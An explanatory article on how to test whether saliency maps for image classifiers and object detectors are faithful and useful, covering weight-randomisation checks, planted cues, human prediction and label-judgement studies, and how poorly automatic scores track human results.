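A good deletion score doesn't show that a method gets its maps from the model. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded where people looked while predicting what an object detector would find in driving scenes. They turned the eye movements into maps and tested the maps on the detector by replacing 1% of the picture at a time with random noise.

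The attention maps scored about as well as maps from a saliency method designed for detectors (t(59) = 0.05, p = 0.96), and their scores correlated at 0.79 across pictures. The attention maps came from an eye tracker with no access to the detector, but they were still accurate, apparently because people and the detector used similar parts of the vehicles.

Deletion tests whether one map is right about one picture. The outline program will pass this test too when the model uses the object, so researchers also need a test that changes the model.

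### Scrambling the model's weights

Weight randomisation is one test of faithfulness. Researchers make a map with the trained model, replace the model's weights with random numbers and make the map again for the same photograph and target. They can randomise all layers at once or start at the output and work backwards, which shows which layers affect the map. Randomising all the weights erases what the model learned about the target, so if the map hardly changes, it can't be based on that learning.

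Adebayo and colleagues described this kind of sanity check in 2018, and Nguyen and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passed it. The outline program would fail because it never uses the model's weights. A method that mainly traces edges may also fail, because the dog's edges are in the photograph regardless of what the model has learned.

Researchers can compare the maps by their rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put all locations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Two soft blobs near the centre of a picture will correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other, so the correlation needs a baseline, such as the correlation between maps of different photographs. With a vision-language model, it makes sense to scramble only the image encoder, because scrambling the text encoder too would change the vector for "dog", and that alone might change the map.

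The test can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't show that a map is right. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass easily, because its output would change with every new set of weights.

Maps from a scrambled model can also be used in a matching study. If participants choose "dog" for 80% of the "dog" maps from the trained model and 75% of those from the scrambled one, most of the correct answers do not depend on what the model learned. If the scrambled model's figure is near chance instead, training affects what people can identify in the maps, though the trained model may still use something other than the dog.

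### Planting a cue

Researchers seldom know for certain what a model uses, but they can make it rely on a chosen cue by training it on photographs in which that cue, such as a coloured tag, goes with one class. They then ask whether people find the cue with the help of the maps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an early example by Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Participants looked at ten predictions, first without explanations and then with them, and said each time whether they would trust the model. Their trust fell when they saw the explanations, as the researchers had intended.

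With planted cues, the training data determine the correct answer, so a map that highlights the animal no longer counts as correct. The outline program would highlight the wolf and lead people to the wrong conclusion. Planted cues therefore complement a matching study well, but they need careful design.

Training a model with a cue doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Researchers should add the cue to photographs of other classes, remove it from photographs of the class it was paired with, and check that the class score follows it. They also need maps from a model trained without the cue. If 80% of participants name snow when they see the biased model's maps, but 60% also name it when they see the unbiased model's, the maps account for only 20 percentage points. The rest comes from people who find snow suspicious anyway. Seeing the same predictions twice may itself lower trust, so it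 is better to show the two conditions to different people.

Participants may ignore the maps. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues found that people who used maps to look for faults in models relied heavily on the predicted labels instead. If the labels in the study are visibly wrong, participants can reject the model without learning anything about the cue, so asking them what the model uses is safer than asking whether they trust it.

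A saliency map can highlight a cue that has a location, such as a tag or a patch of snow, but it can't single out properties of the whole picture, such as brightness, contrast or blur. In the same study that describes the wolves and huskies, participants listed features they thought a network was sensitive to. Features on or near the animal, such as legs or ears, made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from those who didn't. People without maps mentioned the background and colour more often. A method that exposes a planted tag may therefore still distract users from noticing that a model relies on lighting.

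### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can also ask participants to predict the model's output for a new picture, then check the predictions against the actual output. This test is closer to what users want from an explanation, and maps that highlight the background get credit if they help people predict the output.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 64 people predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about, so they had to rely on what they had learned from the examples.

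Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Numerical scores for the examples had no significant effect. The gain from maps is small, and both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by always answering "yes", since the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (six times correctly and four times falsely). Reporting only whether the animal was actually there would have scored 43%. Participants apparently tended to rely on their own judgement of the photograph and corrected too little for the network's errors.

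Over all participants, accuracy was 79.4% for correct detections, 46.9% for false detections and 36.7% for misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false detections and 43.8% for misses. Those are probably the figures for people with maps, since together with 79.4% they average to about 60.6%. If so, people without maps predicted only about 30% of the misses, and most of the benefit of the maps came from predicting misses better. The researchers caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about individual outcomes, partly because they included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing.

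Shitole and colleagues tested prediction with a forced choice. Sixty students saw a photograph with an explanation, then two copies of the photograph with different parts covered. They had to pick the copy that the network would assign to the original class with more confidence. Guessing would average five correct answers out of ten. Participants averaged 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, another saliency method. They averaged 8.6 with attention graphs, which show how the network's confidence falls as individual patches are removed.

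The graphs had an advantage because they displayed the network's scores for partly covered versions of the same photograph. Participants could also click on an answer to highlight the matching parts of the graph. The low scores for ordinary heatmaps are more informative, because they suggest that people can see where a map is red without knowing how covering that area would affect the network's output.

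Good maps do not always improve people's predictions. Qi and colleagues had 68 people predict which vehicles a detector would find and which other things it would mistake for vehicles. In another task, participants saw a detected vehicle partly covered by noise and judged whether the detector's output would change. In a training phase between two rounds of these tasks, everyone saw the detector's hits, misses and false alarms on other pictures, and one group also saw saliency maps.

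After training, participants predicted false alarms better and judged the covered vehicles more accurately, but they didn't get better at telling hits from misses. The maps made no detectable difference to any of these results. Qi and colleagues think participants already looked at the parts the detector used, which fits the good deletion scores of their attention maps. People can learn nothing from an accurate map if it only confirms what they expect.

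### Judging whether a label is right

In a related study, Nguyen and colleagues showed participants a photograph with a network's label and confidence, and asked them to decide whether the label was correct. Participants didn't have to predict the network's behaviour, since they could see its answer. Each person used one of five displays, with the following average accuracies.

| Display added to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
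|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Model-independent salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for small areas that, on their own, give the label the highest possible score. The salient-object map came from PoolNet, a network that highlights whatever stands out in a picture and has no connection to the classifier under study. On ImageNet, this map scored within about half a point of Grad-CAM. With at least 30 people per display, the standard error of that difference is about two points, so a small advantage for either could have gone undetected. But these figures give no evidence that participants benefited from Grad-CAM's access to the classifier.

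Two thirds of the labels were wrong by design, and half of those were on photographs that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Participants with salient-object maps rejected labels more often than the others, which helped them because most labels were wrong. Researchers should report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels, as with "None of them" in a matching study.

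On dog breeds, participants shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or similar photographs did significantly worse than those shown no added display. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps often mark a large part of the dog's body without showing which feature distinguishes the breed. Such a map would do very well in a matching study where the choice is between a dog and a horse.

### Agreement between automatic and human results

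Nguyen and colleagues found that, for correctly classified photographs, automatic scores were at best weakly correlated with how accurately people judged labels. A strong correlation would have let researchers skip many user studies. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.21 with success in the pointing game and 0.22 with the overlap between map and box. Pointing success therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between photographs. For Extremal Perturbation, and for both methods on dog breeds, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged a label correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object.

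Kares and colleagues tested a wider range of scores. They assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME, which covers segments of a picture and records how the output changes. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with maps, estimated how often the network classified such photographs correctly, and predicted its success on six new ones.

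| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the estimates, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Energy pointing (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Participants estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods. Guided Backpropagation was best on four of the seven automatic scores, including deletion and energy pointing, but worst on insertion, so even the two removal tests gave opposite results. Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three methods.

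Kares and colleagues also checked whether participants did better on classes whose maps scored better. Deletion and energy pointing were the only measures whose significant associations were all in the expected direction. An increase of 0.1 in energy pointing was associated with estimates 1.4 points closer to the truth for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points closer for Guided Backpropagation. For LIME, a better insertion score was associated with worse estimates.

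These associations are weaker evidence than they look. Each method had only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes, so one or two easy classes with tidy maps could produce an association alone. The researchers also tested 21 associations. Participants may have used the same rule as the energy pointing game, assuming that the network does well when its maps stay on the object. If so, the agreement reflects how people read maps and doesn't validate either measure as a test of faithfulness.

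Researchers can use automatic scores to discard poor methods or find settings worth testing. The evidence doesn't support using these scores to predict which method will help people most.

### An order of work

The same correct-answer rate can be a good or bad result depending on what the model uses to make its predictions, so it makes sense to find that out first.

**Confirm reliance on the object.** Researchers cover the target object in each photograph, using its outline rather than the saliency map, and measure how much of the score disappears:

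$$R=\frac{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{object covered}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{all covered}}}.$$

If the "dog" score is 0.80 for the full photograph, 0.20 with the dog covered and 0.10 for an empty picture, $R$ is (0.80 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 86%. Covering an equal area of lawn should lower the score much less. Researchers repeat the test with different fills for the covered area and leave out photographs for which the fills disagree or the denominator is close to zero. They sort the others into those where the model clearly relies on the object and those where it clearly doesn't. If the model has too few natural faults to fill the second group, researchers can plant a cue for it to rely on instead of the object.

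A **weight-sensitivity check** takes a few hours of computing and no participants. If a method's maps stay the same after the model's weights are scrambled, researchers can drop the method at this point or keep it as a control.

**This test runs the matching study on both groups of photographs**, those where the model relies on the object and those where it relies on the background, with outline maps as a control. With the figures from the previous section's example, a faithful method should score about 95% on the first group and 20% on the second, while the outline program scores 95% on both. If a method scores 95% and 70%, the formula from that example implies that its maps wrongly highlight the object in (0.70 − 0.20)/0.75, or two thirds, of the photographs in the second group.

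In a **prediction test**, new participants see the method's maps, outline maps or no maps, and predict the model's output for changed or unfamiliar pictures. Comparing the results for the method's maps and the outline maps shows whether any benefit depends on information about the model.

The table below gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern, separately for photographs where the model does and doesn't rely on the object. "Better prediction" means better than with outline maps.

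| Model relies on object | Map changes when weights do | Correct-answer rate | Better prediction | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | Yes | The maps show what the model uses, and people learn from them |
| Yes | Yes | High | No | The maps may be right, but people already expected the model to use the object or can't apply what they see |
| Yes | Yes | Low | No | The maps miss the object, provided that people can read the outline maps |
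| Yes | No | High | No | The maps follow the visible object and are right only because the model uses it too |
| No | Yes | High | No | The maps conceal that the model uses something else |
| No | Yes | Low | Yes | The maps probably show the background or cue that the model uses |
| No | Yes | Low | No | The maps may show the real cue in a form people can't use, or may be wrong |
| No | No | Any | No | The maps contain no useful information about what the model learned |

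Deletion curves help with the two rows in which the model doesn't rely on the object and people seldom identify the target. If removing the highlighted area lowers the score quickly, and much faster than removing random areas of the same size, the maps are probably faithful and the matching study's answer key was wrong for those photographs. If the score falls at the same rate in both cases, the highlights are in the wrong place.

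If maps fail the weight test but participants still predict better with them, that would be surprising, and researchers should look for a leak before believing the result. For instance, the maps might differ in brightness between photographs that the model gets right and wrong, or participants might have learned a pattern from feedback.
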